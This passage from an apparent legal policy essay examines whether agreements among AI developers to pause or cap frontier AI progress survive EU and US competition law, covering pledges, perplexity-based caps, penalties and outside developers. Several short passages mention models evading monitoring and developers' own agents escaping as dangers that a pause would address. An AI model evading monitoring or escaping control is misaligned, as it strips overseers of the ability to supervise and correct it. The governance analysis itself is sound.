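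Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses them under American law. In the first, developers make no commitment and pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to push them. Felstead sees little legal risk in this version because there is no agreement, and the same should hold in Europe if each developer really decides alone.

In the second version, the developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures, and to pause. Felstead considers this the riskiest version because the parties agree to curtail their research and supply.

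The third version replaces the joint contract with separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor. Each developer promises to pause if its own model or another developer's fails. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend in the United States, but points out that one company's failure would still suppress another's output.

Separate contracts would probably make less difference under EU law, where a meeting of minds is enough for an agreement. Each developer would sign because it knew that the others were signing the same terms. The auditor could also be liable, because the Court of Justice held in *AC-Treuhand* (2015) that a consultancy had infringed Article 101 by helping to run cartels. The main advantage of a shared auditor is that the developers need not show each other their test results. The pause would still restrict competition as much as it would under a joint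 contract.

In the fourth version, a law requires the pause. The law could restrict the market more than any contract, because it would also bind developers that refused to sign one. But a developer that only obeys the law makes no agreement with its rivals.

### Why an effective pause looks like an agreement

Felstead identifies a problem for anyone designing a pause. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for leaving make a pause work, but they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

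In the United States, where agreements to restrict output are generally unlawful in themselves, that proof could decide the case. Even a court that examined the reasons for a pause might not accept safety as a defence. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers*, where an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

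The problem is less severe in Europe, where the developers could still seek an exemption. To get one, they have to prove that the benefit is likely to arise, and the same features, such as verification and consequences for breaking the promise, can help them do so. Four developers who promise to pause without either would struggle to prove that any of them will. Even a gentlemen's agreement falls under Article 101(1), so they could weaken their terms until the safety benefit was gone and still need an exemption.

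Binding terms are therefore easier to defend under EU competition law than Felstead's analysis might suggest, but only as far as they are necessary. The payoff tables discussed earlier support a penalty only where a developer would gain by going fast while its rivals were careful. Where it would not gain, verification may be enough.

If a penalty is necessary, the developers must also justify its size. Suppose a developer would gain €200 million by releasing a model ten weeks early, and auditors would detect the breach 80% of the time. If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty has to exceed €200 million ÷ 0.8, or €250 million, to deter the breach. If auditors would detect only half of breaches, it has to exceed €400 million. Better verification therefore allows a smaller penalty. Four developers that set a penalty of €2 billion would have to explain why it was so much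 higher than these amounts.

### The record of non-binding pledges

Developers have signed several pledges that nobody can enforce in court. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set out in it the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

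The companies' record on publication was mixed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so those policies owe little to the pledge. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its finished policy in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's safety information only weeks later. Google said that it was honouring the commitments.

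The more demanding promise, not to build a model whose risks were intolerable, has hardly been tested. Each company chose its own risk thresholds, so an outsider would find it difficult to say that a company had broken the promise.

Two pledges from the autumn of 2026 are too recent to have much of a track record. In September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

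On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

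This record does not quite show that only binding terms work, though the developers might cite it for that. Making the Paris Call enforceable would achieve little, because a company could argue in court that testing had not been "appropriate". The Seoul promise about intolerable risk would be almost as hard to enforce. Both pledges needed clearer terms before anyone could know whether they also needed penalties.

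The late frameworks are better evidence for the developers, because the Seoul deadline was clear and some companies still missed it. But writing a policy takes few resources, and rivals gain almost nothing if a company writes one late, so competition is an unlikely explanation for the delays. Carelessness is more likely, and public criticism may be enough to correct it.

An authority could therefore propose replacing clause 5, the enforcement clause, with a better pledge that carries no penalty. The four developers would name the same tests, the same threshold, a date and an evaluator who publishes the results. The developers could reply that companies sign vague pledges because they do not trust their rivals to keep clear ones. That may be true, but companies may also accept clear terms more readily when a breach would only embarrass them. The law does not require the developers to try the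 pledge for a year first, particularly if an attack could come sooner. Without that trial, though, they would need other evidence that one of them would break the pledge, such as internal plans for a release that it would forbid.

### Limits measured by text prediction

A binding cap must also limit something measurable. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed such a cap in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

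Their suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without these details, nobody could yet judge whether such a limit was indispensable. The proposal also might not require an agreement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each developer could adopt the common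 limits individually.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of an AI speed limit on 4 December but raised three objections to using perplexity as the measure, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses what the model later gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would therefore reach a limit first, even though it scores 137 to o3's 149.

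Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was no weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic's reply, developers could use the time to find better training methods.

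These technical problems are also serious legal ones, because a cap that blocks a weaker model but allows a stronger one restricts competition without reliably delivering the benefit meant to justify the restriction. If the cap also moved developers to a more dangerous kind of training, it could make the public less safe.

A cap on perplexity still has some value. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at constant perplexity, models that anyone can download have improved about half as fast as the best such models have overall, with a range from 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which could give safety work valuable time. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially once a cap had given companies a reason to put their effort elsewhere.

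Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. The same cap could therefore stop one developer and leave another room to grow. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, and a perplexity cap would not have limited it.

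A limit on computing power might be harder to evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the work that such a limit should cover. They want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their projects, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. This makes technical sense but creates a legal problem, because restricting harmless projects goes further than safety requires. The developers would have to show that a narrower definition would be too easy to evade.

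Besides loss, Kaplan recommends tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit based on the ability to evade monitoring would be much easier to justify than one based on general capability, because it would restrict only models that people can no longer supervise. Altman and Brockman suggest something similar, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

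Any of these measures can reveal commercial information. When Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Under clause 4, each developer should therefore report to an auditor, who would tell the other developers only whether it had stayed within the limit.

### Developers outside the agreement

Even a well-measured cap may achieve little if other developers exceed it. The four developers in the example agreement would cover much more of their market than the two out of ten washing-machine producers in the Commission's example, but one dangerous model from an outsider could still undo much of the benefit.

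Developers outside the commitments are close behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December the best model that anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Suppose clause 4 halves the speed of the four developers, while an outsider three months behind them continues at normal speed. A capability that the developers would have reached in two months now takes them four months. One that they would have reached in twelve months now takes them twenty-four, but the outsider reaches it in fifteen. The cap therefore delays the first appearance of any capability by at most three months, however long it lasts.

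Three months may be an underestimate. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and the leading companies have internal models well ahead of their public ones. Outsiders also learn from the leaders, so they might slow down if the leaders did. The developers would need evidence on these points, because a cap that gained three months would be much harder to defend than one that gained two years.

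How many developers a commitment must cover depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals can use any sufficiently capable model, the least careful developer matters most, and restraining the others does little once a developer outside the agreement has caught up. If the danger is that a developer's own agents escape, each careful developer removes part of it. In the earlier illustration, an agreement raised the chance that all four developers would wait for adequate safeguards from 66% to 92%. If a fifth developer outside the agreement is 90% likely to wait, the agreement still raises the chance that all five wait from 59% to 83%. If the fifth is only 50% likely to wait, the agreement raises that chance from 33% to 46%.

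Clause 2, the minimum safeguards, can therefore be worth having even if only some developers sign, at least against accidents. Clause 4 depends much more on who has not signed. The four developers should let any other developer join on the same terms, and should suspend the cap if an outsider catches up with them.

### American arguments for narrower structures

Several American commentators think developers can cooperate on safety without special permission. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI needed an exemption, and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have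 a long history of presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

Hanley and Rao call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Like the Chamber's contributors, they write about American law and do not apply the indispensability test. But their suggestions are relevant in Europe as evidence of practicable alternatives. If a standard-setting body could agree on the tests in clause 1 and the safeguards in clause 2, the four developers would have to explain why they needed a private contract for either.

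A standard-setting body would help less with clause 4. It can define a safe model, but a rule against improving models too quickly still limits output, whoever writes it. The contributors who trust existing law have mostly not shown that it would permit such a rule, and one of them preferred advance regulation by the state.

### Limits on the five clauses

The Commission's conditions for sustainability standards are a useful guide to drafting safety commitments. The Commission is unlikely to object to a sustainability standard if, among other things, the process is open to all competitors, nobody has to join, participants remain free to exceed the standard, and they exchange no sensitive information beyond what the standard requires. It allows the requirements to bind those who join. Enforcement is therefore not a problem in itself under the guidelines, provided that the companies enforce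 only a minimum.

Applied to the example agreement, these conditions and the alternatives discussed so far suggest a narrower text:

| Clause | Narrower version |
|---|---|
| 1. Tests | Developers send results to an independent body, which warns the others of flaws but passes on no scores, release dates or product plans |
| 2. Safeguards | The minimum applies to named dangers, and each developer may exceed it and choose how to meet it |
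| 3. Release | The wait applies only to models that reach a named dangerous capability, and ends after a fixed time unless the evaluator has found a serious fault |
| 4. Pace | A developer pauses only when its own model fails a test of whether people can still monitor and control it |
| 5. Enforcement | An auditor checks compliance, and penalties are no larger than necessary and go to independent safety research |

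The new clause 4 replaces the speed limit with a conditional pause. A developer that made a breakthrough could use it, sell it and take customers from the others, as long as it could still control the model. To keep a general cap as well, the four would have to identify a danger that the control test would miss. The best candidate is that every model passes the test but all of them improve faster than anyone can prepare for.

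A milder measure than a cap may also address that danger. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The wait gives the company time to study a model before the model helps build its successor, and does not by itself keep anything from customers. The other three developers could adopt the same rule. Since Anthropic adopted it alone, they would have trouble proving that they needed a contract to wait 14 days, but they might need one to wait three months.

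An end date would make clauses 3 and 4 easier to defend. Six months would be a reasonable first term. At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete almost triples in that time, so evidence from before the term began would be about much weaker models. To renew the restrictions, the developers should have to show again that the danger remains, that outsiders have not caught up, and that no milder safeguard has become available.
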